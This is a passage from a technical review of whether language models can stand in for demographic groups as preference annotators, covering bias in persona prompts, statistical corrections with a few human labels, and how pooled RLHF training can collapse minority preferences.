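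Combining attributes did not help. The largest loss in the study, 0.087, came from asking instruction-tuned models to rate offensiveness as Black women. Larger models matched annotators better overall, but they gained no more from a profile than small ones (the correlation between size and gain was 0.016). A second prompt had the model state its own demographics in an interview. On average, this made instruction-tuned models match all 16 groups less well, while base models still moved closer to every group.

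One weakness in the measurements is that many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and one person's rating cannot show how a group is divided. With a single rater, the score favours a model that confidently guesses near the group's middle rating over one that reproduces the group's spread of ratings. If 80% of a group would choose the first rating and 20% the second, a model that always picks the first will score higher on average than one that gives the correct probabilities. Occhipinti and colleagues checked for such problems by testing only whether the model's most likely rating was also the group's most common one. The direction of the effect stayed the same for 14 of the 16 groups.

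Profiles raised the base models' scores by 0.014, but this gain is not a good reason to use base models as annotators. When neither had a profile, instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than base models.

### Asking what share of a group would agree

A developer can also ask the model to estimate how a group would answer, instead of asking it to answer as a member of that group. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" about 120 online comments. They compared the models' estimates with the share of real people who had called each comment toxic. About 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had judged each comment.

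A model's single estimate of the share of women who find a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. This is possible because each woman can only answer yes or no, so if the true share is 60%, one woman's answer puts it at 0% or 100%. The expected squared error is $p(1-p)/k$ for $k$ women, where $p$ is the true share, and $\mu^2 + V$ for a model, where $\mu$ is its consistent error and $V$ is the variance between repeated estimates. $V$ was small, so the model did better whenever its consistent error was small compared with the disagreement among women. Asking the model again helped little because repetition leaves $\mu$ unchanged.

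Matching four people is a low standard, because on an evenly split question the average of four answers is typically wrong by 25 percentage points, compared with seven for the average of 50. But if a group makes up 5% of a pool, there may be no one from that group who judged a given pair of replies. If the result holds for such pairs, a model's estimate could be more informative than what a developer usually has.

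The result is compatible with the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found because the two studies measured different things. Amin and colleagues measured the overall accuracy of an estimate. A model can do well on this measure by identifying the comments that nearly everyone finds toxic, even if it captures nothing specific to women. The change in score in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* isolates the effect of naming the group in the prompt.

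Amin and colleagues also ran a test of that kind, comparing the real gap between two groups on each comment with the gap between a person's or model's estimates for them. For men and non-binary people, the two gaps had a correlation of 0.31 when members of those groups made the estimates, but only 0.05 to 0.08 for three of the large models. For women and men, the correlation was 0.27 for people and 0.34 for the best model, which was not a significant difference. Neither people nor models estimated the gaps well, but most models did worse than people when the comparison involved the rarer group.

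On a separate set of safety ratings, the models generally made larger errors for less common racial groups, for example for Black raters than for White raters. Errors also grew for all 16 models tested as the target narrowed from college graduates to female graduates, and then to Black or Latina female graduates. But for several models, errors fell when the target narrowed from Generation Z to less educated Generation Z men.

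Tuning had a similar effect to the one in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*. It raised the systematic error in Gemma 3 12B's estimates for women from one percentage point to 10. Amin and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models too cautious about toxicity, which would fit with models overestimating offence before they receive a profile. The tuned models were still more accurate overall, because their estimates varied much less.

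Step-by-step reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse. One comment included the phrase "men are trash", and 89% of non-binary annotators called it toxic. Qwen3 32B estimated 42%, after reasoning that the comment did not target non-binary people. Its reasoning addressed whom the comment insulted instead of how people would react to it.

### Do models exaggerate group differences or flatten them?

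Wang, Yen and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that models understated the differences between groups rather than exaggerating them. They gave 11 open-weight models eight of a real person's survey answers and 15 demographic facts, then asked for that person's answers to other questions. In two US surveys, the differences between groups in the models' answers were typically about a fifth as large as the real ones. On the survey about economic inequality, the models reproduced 42% of the real differences, while a statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions reproduced about 80%.

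Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a government priority. Seven of the 11 models put the two groups within five points of each other. Seven also reversed a 34-point difference between Catholics and atheists over whether the government is responsible for retirement income.

The findings conflict partly because the studies counted different sets of differences. Wang, Yen and Ku measured shrinkage only where the real difference was at least five points, and in the offensiveness data only Black annotators differed from the average by that much. Suppose naming a group always moves a model's answers by four points, whatever the group thinks. That shift would create a difference where none exists, but would reproduce only a fifth of a real 20-point difference. The same fault would therefore look like exaggeration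 in one study and flattening in the other.

The choice of measure matters too. As part of their evidence of exaggeration, Chen and colleagues measured what share of the variation in simulated answers political views explained. That share rises when members of a group answer alike, even if the gap between groups is modest, and models do make them answer alike. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave an identical pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time with GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, compared with at most 7.6% for two real people matched in the same way. But Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups were too large, so the questions and models probably matter as well.

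A model can reproduce a known group difference without understanding the people in the group. Wang, Yen and Ku showed this by giving each model one person's earlier answers with another person's demographic profile. In the real survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to hold investments such as stocks outside a retirement account. In the simulated answers, the gap was 51 points when people were grouped by the income stated in the prompt, but only two points when they were grouped by their actual income. The models used the stated income and made little use of what the person's own answers implied.

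Demographic labels worked much better for people's circumstances than for their attitudes. The language models reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances such as savings and debts but only 22% of the differences in opinions, while the statistical model reproduced 92% and 77% respectively. A preference between two chatbot replies seems closer to an opinion than to a financial circumstance.

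Larger models did better in this study, reproducing 6 to 18 points more of the differences than smaller ones from the same family. Even the best models, which included newer commercial ones, reproduced only about 60%. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that size made no difference, but it measured how much a profile improved a model's ratings, so the two findings are compatible.

Simulated answers are not always least accurate for minorities. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated and real answers to 100 questions from Pew's surveys. For the best of the five models tested, answers given as Black people were closest to the real ones and answers given as White people were furthest away. The comparison measured how close the simulation was, not whether the profile helped, so it doesn't directly conflict with the harm on offensiveness. It does show that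 which groups are simulated most accurately can change with the task.

An interview format improved the match in that study but worsened it for instruction-tuned models in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, so a prompt that works for survey questions may not work for ratings. Two of the five models were further from people's answers than random guessing. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, often predicted the majority answer correctly but put over 99.9% of the probability on a single option in 88% of cases. This model would score far better on a measure that checks only the most likely answer than on one that compares distributions.

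Almost all of this evidence is American. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* found that in Singapore, GPT-5.4 estimated average opinions moderately well but understated how much people differed. The paper also describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. Christians, unlike Chinese people, are a minority in Singapore, so accuracy may depend more on how often a group appears in training text than on its local size.

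### Tests on choices between replies

Most of these studies used ratings of a single text or answers to survey questions. Choices between two replies could be easier to predict, because one reply is often plainly better. Adding a demographic profile could also improve those predictions less, since age or race may have little to do with which explanation of a tax form someone prefers.

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, tested how well models could use a PRISM participant's profile to predict which of two replies the participant had preferred. GPT-4 was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but the profile seems to have contributed little to this accuracy. With only the least informative attribute left in the profile, GPT-4 was still right 73% of the time. The accuracy of Cohere's Command R+ fell from 72% to 67%, so the rest of the profile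 had added about five points.

They also had the models rate their certainty. GPT-4's certainty was above a set threshold for only 12% of the choices, and it was right on 91% of those. When it was given only the least informative attribute, its certainty passed the threshold almost as often, and it was right 88% of the time. Its certainty therefore seems to depend more on how clearly one reply is better than on how much it is told about the person. Keeping only the confident judgements would remove many of the close choices, on which groups are most likely to differ.

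These results pool all participants, so they don't show whether a profile helps some groups and hurts others. The simulated twins in PRISM-X also chose between models, but Kirk and colleagues built them from much more than a demographic label. The models Dong and colleagues tested are more than two years old, and current ones may do better.

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* describes HUMAINE, an evaluation whose data would allow a better test. Each demographic group supplied enough comparisons to measure a judge's accuracy for that group to within about two points. A researcher could give a model both conversations from a comparison and ask which one the participant preferred, first with no profile, then with the participant's group, then with a different group. If the model were as accurate with the wrong group as with the right one, the label would add nothing. If it were more accurate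 with no profile, as happened with offensiveness ratings, the label would make the synthetic annotator worse.

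## Can a few human labels correct many synthetic ones?

A synthetic annotator can be useful despite its mistakes if a developer measures them. When real members of a group judge some of the same pairs as the model, the developer can work out the model's average error and subtract it from the rest of the model's output. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a general method whose confidence intervals are valid regardless of which model makes the predictions.

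Suppose a developer wants to know how often members of group B prefer the longer of two replies. A model answering as a member of B labels 10,000 pairs and picks the longer reply in 60% of them. The developer then draws another 100 pairs at random and asks a different, randomly chosen member of B to judge each one. The model labels these pairs too:

| | Person chose longer | Person chose shorter |
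|---|---|---|
| Model chose longer | 37 | 25 |
| Model chose shorter | 5 | 33 |

The model picked the longer reply 62 times and the people picked it 42 times, so the model is 20 points too high on average. Subtracting 20 points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 40%.

The general formula, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it, includes a setting $\lambda$ for how far to rely on the model:

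$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \lambda\,\hat{y}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is a machine label, $y$ is a human label, $N$ is the number of pairs that only the model judged, and $n$ is the number that people judged too. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the calculation above, and setting it to 0 gives the plain human average, 42%. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the machine labels are biased.

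Relying fully on the model can make the estimate less precise. In the example, the margin of error is 9.7 points with the human labels alone and 10.0 with $\lambda = 1$, because the model disagreed with people on 30 pairs and those disagreements add noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore choose $\lambda$ from the data, which they found is essentially never worse than using human labels alone. The best value here is about 0.46, which gives an estimate of 41% with a margin of 8.6 points. Reaching that margin with human labels alone would take about 126 of them, so the 10,000 machine labels improve precision as much as 26 more human labels would.

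### Why the gain is smallest where models are worst

With plenty of machine labels and the best $\lambda$, $n$ human labels become worth

$$\frac{n}{1 - r^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between human and machine labels on the same items. Results from earlier studies give a rough idea of what to expect. For choices between two replies, the table converts agreement into a correlation by assuming that both people and the model split evenly.

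| Labels | Correlation | What 100 human labels would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o twins in PRISM-X, reading a person's conversations | 0.22 | 105 |
| Gemini personas in the European Social Survey | 0.28 | 109 |
| GPT-4 predicting PRISM participants' choices | 0.46 | 127 |
| A hypothetical, very accurate model | 0.90 | 526 |

If a model overstated every rating by the same amount, its ratings would correlate perfectly with people's and the correction would remove the error completely. Errors that vary from pair to pair reduce the gain, because knowing their average doesn't help correct any particular pair. If the correlation is 0.46 for the majority and 0.2 for a minority, 100 human labels become as useful as 127 for the majority and 104 for the minority, which probably had fewer labels to begin with.

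The developer also has to measure the error separately for each group. Suppose a model's estimates are 20 points too high for group A and correct for group B, and the groups are equal in size. Subtracting the average error of 10 points leaves A 10 points too high and makes B 10 points too low. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which correcting the overall average increased bias for women by 58.5% while reducing it for non-Hispanic White respondents by 44.7%.

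### Choosing whom to ask

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) estimates a separate average for each group and tries to collect its limited human labels where the language model is least reliable. Its method, Perspective-Driven Inference, starts with a random batch of human labels. A second model then learns to predict, from an annotator's demographics, the squared difference between the language model's rating and the annotator's. The larger the predicted difference, the more likely the method is to request that person's label in the next batch. The method updates these predictions after each batch and finally weights each label by the inverse of its probability of being selected.

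They tested this on ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were. Each trial used 200 of 1,000 human ratings, and the average of all 1,000 served as the truth. These are the results for offensiveness with GPT-5.2, averaged over 20 trials, with errors in percentage points:

| Method | Intervals containing the true group average | Average error | Error, 18–34 | Error, 35–49 | Error, 50 and over |
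|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no profile | 11.7% | 20.11 | 14.05 | 18.38 | 27.90 |
| GPT-5.2, shown examples | 53.3% | 14.21 | 8.01 | 10.06 | 24.54 |
| GPT-5.2, persona prompt | 13.3% | 19.68 | 13.12 | 17.50 | 28.40 |
| Corrected, people sampled uniformly | 95.0% | 3.86 | 2.38 | 3.57 | 5.64 |
| Corrected, people sampled by predicted error | 95.0% | 6.04 | 7.31 | 5.57 | 5.24 |

For people aged 50 and over, the error fell from 28.40 points with a persona prompt to 5.24 with the full method. Almost all of that improvement came from the correction, since uniform sampling alone had reduced the error to 5.64. Targeting the labels reduced it by another 0.4 points but made the estimates for both younger groups worse.

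Adults under 35 supplied 85 labels per trial instead of 87, a difference too small to explain why their error tripled. Uneven weights are a likely cause. The chance of selection depends on gender, race and education as well as age, so people of the same age get different weights, which makes the estimate less precise, as Kish's formula predicts.

Targeting did more for politeness. It raised the number of labels per trial from people aged 50 and over from 9.2 to 12.2 and cut the error for that group from 13.63 points to 11.23, although the average error across ages again rose slightly. But targeting doesn't always find the groups that need more labels. On offensiveness, where demographic prompts had hurt the match with Black annotators most, it collected fewer labels from Black annotators than uniform sampling (6.8 compared with 9.0). In simulations, targeting helped when the human labels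 covered at least a fifth of the items, and most clearly when the smaller group made up under 10% of the data and the model's error rates differed between groups by more than 20 points.

Mehrotra and colleagues did not use the plain average of the human labels as a baseline. Their results therefore show that adding 200 human ratings to GPT-5.2's greatly improves on GPT-5.2 alone, but not how much GPT-5.2 added to the human ratings.

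A developer also has to decide which questions need the most human labels. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, show that this depends on how much of the variation in human answers remains after the correction, not on the model's accuracy or the amount of human disagreement. If everyone prefers reply 1 and the model always picks reply 2, its accuracy is zero, but a handful of labels would correct it. A model that is right 70% of the time but makes scattered mistakes needs many more. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict the remaining variation for new questions from past surveys that have both human and machine answers. A poor prediction wastes some labels but doesn't bias the final estimates.

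### When the human labels are skewed too

The correction makes the model match the people who supplied the labels, even if those people are unlike the rest of their group.

In the earlier case of selection within groups, 40% of B prefer reply 1, but 55% of B's annotators do. If a model correctly picks reply 1 for 40% of its B personas, its estimate is 15 points below the annotators' figure, and the correction with $\lambda = 1$ raises it to 55%. Holtdirk and colleagues found signs that a model's outside knowledge might offset a skewed sample, but the correction discards that knowledge because it treats the sample as the truth.

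Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that every method they compared, including using human labels alone, is biased when the chance of a label being missing depends on what the label would have been. They also warn that measuring a model's error on its own training data makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

The developer can correct for uneven selection if each person's chance of taking part is known, as it is in Perspective-Driven Inference, or can be estimated, as in propensity weighting. Tigre and Souto use such estimates to correct synthetic panels of consumers, with which companies test products and prices. They distinguish a panel that simulates the wrong mix of people from one that gives the wrong answers for the right people. Weights can fix the mix, but only human answers can show whether the simulated answers are wrong.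 Their estimator combines the two repairs:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{m}_i + \frac{R_i}{\hat{p}_i}\,(y_i - \hat{m}_i)\right]$$

The sum covers everyone invited to take part. For each person $i$, $\hat{m}_i$ is a prediction of their answer, which can draw on the language model's answer, $R_i$ is 1 if they responded and 0 if not, and $\hat{p}_i$ is their estimated chance of responding.

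In simulations, the bias stayed below 0.03 as long as either the predicted answers or the estimated chances of responding were right. When people's decision to respond depended on the answer itself, the bias was about 0.233 and the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

The method also requires a record of everyone invited, including those who never replied. Neither of the two real datasets that Tigre and Souto examined had one, and a task open to anyone on a crowdwork platform doesn't produce one. A follow-up such as PRISM-X comes closer, because the researchers have earlier answers from the people who didn't return. But those answers could only help make the follow-up sample more representative of PRISM's original participants, who were volunteers.

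### How many people is a model worth?

Prediction-powered inference needs human answers to the question being studied. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) instead uses human answers to similar questions. This suits preference data because nearly every prompt is new.

Huang and colleagues limit the number of simulated answers. Suppose a model says 60% when the truth is 40%. An ordinary 95% interval based on 20 simulated answers includes 40%, but one based on 100 doesn't. They look for the largest number of answers at which slightly widened intervals still contain the human result on most of the test questions. After adjusting for the widening, they interpret this number as how many people the model is worth.

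On 385 questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as a random sample of 58 people, the best result of the eight models tested. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 points on a yes-or-no question. When the models simulated pupils' answers to school mathematics questions, all eight were as informative as about 20 people or fewer. Newer models may do better. The estimate of 58 is an average over questions about a whole population, so the model may be much less informative about a small group.

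### Synthetic answers as a predictor

*Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) compared synthetic answers with the methods a survey statistician would otherwise use. The data came from a Korean survey of 8,675 people, divided into 14 groups by sex and age. A language model separately answered the same questions while playing invented Koreans. Kim repeatedly drew samples of 50 to 800 survey respondents and tried to estimate each group's true figure. The main comparison covered six habits, such as using YouTube.

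For groups with some respondents, the regression behind MRP was more accurate than every other method that used only the sample. With 100 people, it was as accurate as raw group averages from about 384 people. Raking performed almost exactly like the raw averages.

Kim then removed all of a group's respondents and estimated its figure from the other groups. How the synthetic answers entered the calculation made a large difference:

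- As a starting guess for the group, to be updated by real answers, they had an average error of 14.4 points. The error was the same with 50 respondents and with 800, because none of the respondents belonged to the missing group.
- With a correction learned from the other groups, the error was 9.5 points with 50 respondents, compared with 11.1 for MRP. But MRP overtook this method as the sample grew, and a slightly stronger version of MRP removed most of its advantage even at 50.
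- As an extra predictor inside MRP, answers from Google's Gemini cut the error to 8.3 points with 50 respondents. They still helped with 800, when MRP's own error had fallen to 4.6.

The last approach works because the regression uses the other groups to estimate how much weight to give the synthetic figures. Those figures can all be too high, as long as they tend to be higher for groups whose true figures are higher. This could help with the problem Buttice and Highton identified, that MRP needs strong group-level predictors, which preference data mostly lack. But Kim added this version after seeing the main results, and answers from a second model helped much less. Predicting who uses YouTube may also be easier than predicting which reply someone prefers.

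Researchers can also weight synthetic respondents. *Prompts to Proxies* (Wang, Khoo and Wang, 2025) generates a varied set of simulated people and weights them so that their combined answers match published survey totals, without trying to match demographics. On questions left out of the fitting, the average squared error across 14 Pew surveys was 0.014, or roughly 12 percentage points in the share choosing each answer. The method costs about 80 cents per survey, but it targets whole populations and requires human totals on related questions, which few preference datasets could supply for a small group.

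### Weights compared with added data

A developer with some real data from an underrepresented group can either give it more weight or generate more data like it. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, November 2026) showed that the two methods are equivalent if the generator reproduces the group perfectly and data are unlimited. In practice, the generator introduces errors that reweighting avoids, but it can also fill gaps between the few real examples.

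In a simulation of two groups, the share of actual positives that a classifier identified differed between the groups by 28.0 points with the raw data, 23.6 after reweighting, and 21.4 with SMOTE, which creates new examples by interpolating between similar real ones. Accuracy was 73.5% with reweighting and 75.6% with SMOTE. The results were unstable when one group became extremely scarce.

These classifiers used tables of numbers, and their synthetic examples were new cases whose labels the researchers had fixed in advance. A synthetic annotator is riskier because it supplies the label itself. The closest equivalent to those synthetic examples in preference data would be to paraphrase prompts and replies that real members of a group had judged, and keep the members' original choices as the labels. That might help a reward model generalise, but it would add no new opinions.

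### From a corrected average to training labels

A reward model needs a label for each pair, but knowing that B prefers the longer reply in 40% of pairs does not show which pairs those are. A developer could lower all the model's predicted probabilities until they averaged 40%. This would not change how the pairs rank by predicted probability, so a pair the model had misjudged relative to the others would stay misjudged. In PAIR, copying labels similarly restored the average without clearly improving individual predictions.

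Another option is to correct the training loss, which is also an average. The developer would add up the loss on the machine labels, then use the human-labelled pairs to correct it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{\ell}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\ell_j - \lambda\,\hat{\ell}_j\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss computed with the human label and $\hat{\ell}$ the loss with the machine label. Angelopoulos and colleagues provide guarantees for logistic regression, which covers a simple Bradley-Terry model. A large network is harder to correct this way. On a pair where the person and the model disagree, let $m$ be the margin in favour of the person's choice. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected term is

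$$-\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m) = -m$$

which keeps falling as $m$ grows. A network that can memorise individual pairs could therefore lower its loss without limit by exaggerating the few human labels that contradict the model. A smaller $\lambda$ slows this down but doesn't stop it.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler mixture with DPO in *Who Should We Listen to More?* A small language model predicted the probability that each persona would prefer each reply, and three larger models estimated where those predictions were worst. The method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), requested the true labels for 20% of the comparisons and used the predicted probabilities as labels for the rest. WAPA can prioritize a chosen group, people whose preferences the small model predicts badly, or both.

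Training on this mixture achieved 75% to 86% of the improvement from replacing every machine label with a true one. The best alternative method of choosing the 20% achieved 50% to 59%. Ding and colleagues also tried a version that corrected the machine labels using prediction-powered inference, which made little difference on average but improved predictions for the tenth of personas whom the trained model served worst.

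The "true" labels in these training experiments were also synthetic, taken from a dataset of role-played preferences. The experiments therefore show that a few labels from a better source can improve many from a worse one, but they do not show that the result matches any real group. With real annotators, WAPA would also depend on the chosen people agreeing to answer, and the people whose preferences models predict worst may be the hardest to recruit.

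## Would a model trained on representative data represent everyone?

Suppose a dataset matches the target population perfectly and, as in the A/B example, 55% of people prefer reply 1 and 45% prefer reply 2. The tuned model can still give nearly everyone reply 1, because training turns the two shares into a single difference in reward and tuning then magnifies it.

### How a 55% majority becomes 88%

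The reward gap that fits a 55–45 split is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. By the formula for the optimal policy, tuning multiplies the odds of reply 1 by the exponential of that gap divided by $\beta$, the strength of the drift penalty. If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply, the tuned model gives reply 1 with probability

$$\frac{p^{1/\beta}}{p^{1/\beta} + (1-p)^{1/\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 1$ this is 55%, the same as in the population. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 88%.

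With the uncorrected figure of 64%, the model would have given the majority's reply 99.7% of the time. Reweighting raises the minority's reply from about one answer in 300 to one in eight, which is still far below the 45% of people who prefer it.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case, in which tuning virtually eliminates a minority preference, "preference collapse". A small $\beta$ is one cause, and the starting model is another. Even with $\beta = 1$, a starting model that gives reply 1 only 10% of the time will give it about 12% of the time after tuning, although most people prefer it. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a reply's probability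 is the product of the probabilities of its words.

These figures assume an accurate reward model and tuning that runs to the optimum. Stopping early weakens the effect. But some developers discard the minority's judgements before training begins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects reduce several people's judgements of a pair to the majority's choice, which records a 55–45 split as if it were unanimous.

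### What a pooled reward measures

With more than two replies, the majority's favourite doesn't always get the highest score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a single set of Bradley-Terry scores to people who disagree ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies.

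Suppose 55% of people rank three replies in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other 45% rank them 2, 3, 1. Reply 1 wins 55% of the votes against each of the others, so its average is 55%. Reply 2 wins 45% against reply 1 and 100% against reply 3, an average of 72.5%. So the reward model scores reply 2 highest, although most people prefer reply 1.

This protects the minority from its last choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours replies that are broadly acceptable over those with stronger but narrower support, and critics complain that it rewards blandness. Under Borda count, the result also depends on which replies the developer happened to generate. Without reply 3, reply 1 would win by 55% to 45%. Adding paraphrases of an existing reply can change the scores too.

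A comparison records which reply someone preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and could mention Pell Grants, an American aid scheme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grants brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet 80% of users will choose the reply that leaves them out. In the original example, the customers were disproportionately well off, but a perfectly representative sample of a population that is 80% well off would have the same effect.

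Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from comparisons like these. Pooled training does get the order right under some conditions, such as when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every reply. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet that condition because a small group cares far more about one reply.

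### How much welfare can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss by "distortion", the highest average benefit any policy could achieve divided by the average benefit the trained model achieves, in the worst case. They assumed that each person values every reply between 0 and 1 and chooses between two replies with probability $\sigma(s(u_1 - u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values and $s$ is how sharply people respond to a difference. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

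$$\frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

even with unlimited data. For $s = 5$ this is about 2.5.

A small example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of people value reply 1 at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the other 80% value reply 1 at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. When $s = 5$, the first group nearly always chooses reply 1 over another reply, and the second group chooses it 38% of the time because the difference in value is small for them. Reply 1 therefore wins almost exactly half its comparisons and looks no better than the rest, even though its average value is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

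RLHF and DPO can do worse than this limit. Without a drift penalty, their distortion for $s = 5$ could be as high as 6.4. With a penalty, it can grow exponentially with $s$, because the model may have to choose between two replies that annotators rarely compared with each other. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose replies people would, on average, prefer at least as often as those of any rival policy. But the guarantee applies to the average across people and doesn't protect the minority. In a simple 55–45 split with no drift penalty, the policy always gives the reply the majority prefers.

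Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) proved in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that unlimited, error-free comparisons can leave a model far from the best it could be, even when all the annotators agree. They treated a model as having a limited number of ways to answer and no reliable way of telling which suits each prompt. Suppose a direct style is worth 1 on two prompts and 0 on a third, a careful style is worth 0.9 on all three, and another style is worth 1 on the third prompt only. The careful style has the highest total value, 2.7, but the direct style wins the most comparisons, and so has the highest Borda count, with a total value of only 2. In the worst case, the loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of styles.

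These are all worst cases, so they don't show how much a typical model loses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss in a real population, though for coffee instead of chatbot replies. They took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, and trained several methods to choose which coffees to serve. They then used the ratings of people left out of training to measure each group's satisfaction.

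The training and test data came from the same population, so the sample was representative by design. Nash learning gave higher average satisfaction than serving coffees at random, but lower satisfaction for several groups. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group would have been 28% more satisfied with the mix of coffees that suited it best. Serving coffees at random left a gap of 12%, and a method given each person's group memberships left 8%. Brodkey and colleagues picked some of the groups because those groups' tastes differed from the average, so randomly chosen groups would probably show smaller gaps.

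Collecting different data from annotators could reduce the loss. Zhao and colleagues point out that a small number of ratings of how good each reply is would make up for most of what comparisons leave out. PRISM's sliders provide such ratings, but people use the slider so differently that a developer would have to calibrate the ratings first. Halpern and colleagues show that collecting two comparisons per person, under fairly mild conditions, makes it possible to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one split into two camps with strong opposing preferences, which is impossible with only one comparison per person. The dataset must also record which judgements came from the same annotator.

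### What the alternatives give up

Suppose the 55% and the 45% are two fixed camps that care equally about getting their preferred reply. The table shows how often each camp would get it:

| What the model does | Majority | Minority | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's reply | 100% | 0% | 55% |
| Pooled tuning with $\beta = 0.1$ | 88% | 12% | 54% |
| Matches the spread of views | 55% | 45% | 50.5% |
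| Does its best for the worse-off camp | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives each user their own camp's reply | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the model can't tell users apart and the aim is to please as many people as possible, preference collapse is the right result. The other approaches are fairer but satisfy fewer people on average. The loss is small in a 55–45 split and much larger in a 90–10 split, where always giving the majority's reply satisfies 90% of people and serving both camps equally satisfies 50%.

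Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF in 2024, which trains a model to maximise the reward of the group it serves worst. This requires comparing rewards between groups, which preference data alone can't support. Adding ten points to all of one group's rewards wouldn't change its choices, but it could turn the worst-off group into the best-off. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a weighted average is the only way of combining people's rewards that gives the same best policy for every set of rewards that fits the data.

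Ramesh and colleagues' group-robust method avoids the problem by giving more weight to the group with the highest training loss. But loss also depends on how much a group's members disagree. If a group is evenly split on every pair, its average loss can't fall below 0.69, whereas a group split 90–10 can reach 0.33. The divided group could keep gaining weight even though no other set of scores would fit it better.

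Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a version that needs no group labels. Their reward model gives each reply a range of scores instead of one, so a developer can favour replies whose lowest plausible score is still good. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The most cautious version of their model did so on 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. This caution would also penalise any reply that a minority strongly dislikes, however much everyone else values it.

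**Matching the spread of views.** Xiao and colleagues replaced the drift penalty with a bonus for variety, chosen so that a 55–45 split in the reward model becomes a 55–45 split in the tuned model. The first version sometimes produced nonsense, including a reply that repeated "thank" hundreds of times. A second version applied the bonus only to replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model. With $\beta = 1$, it reduced the mismatch between Llama-2-7B and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best-matching version produced replies about twice as long as standard training did.

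A more basic drawback of matching is that each user gets a reply at random. That may be reasonable when someone asks for a novel to read, but if 10% of annotators prefer a false answer about vaccines, few people would want a model to give it one time in ten.

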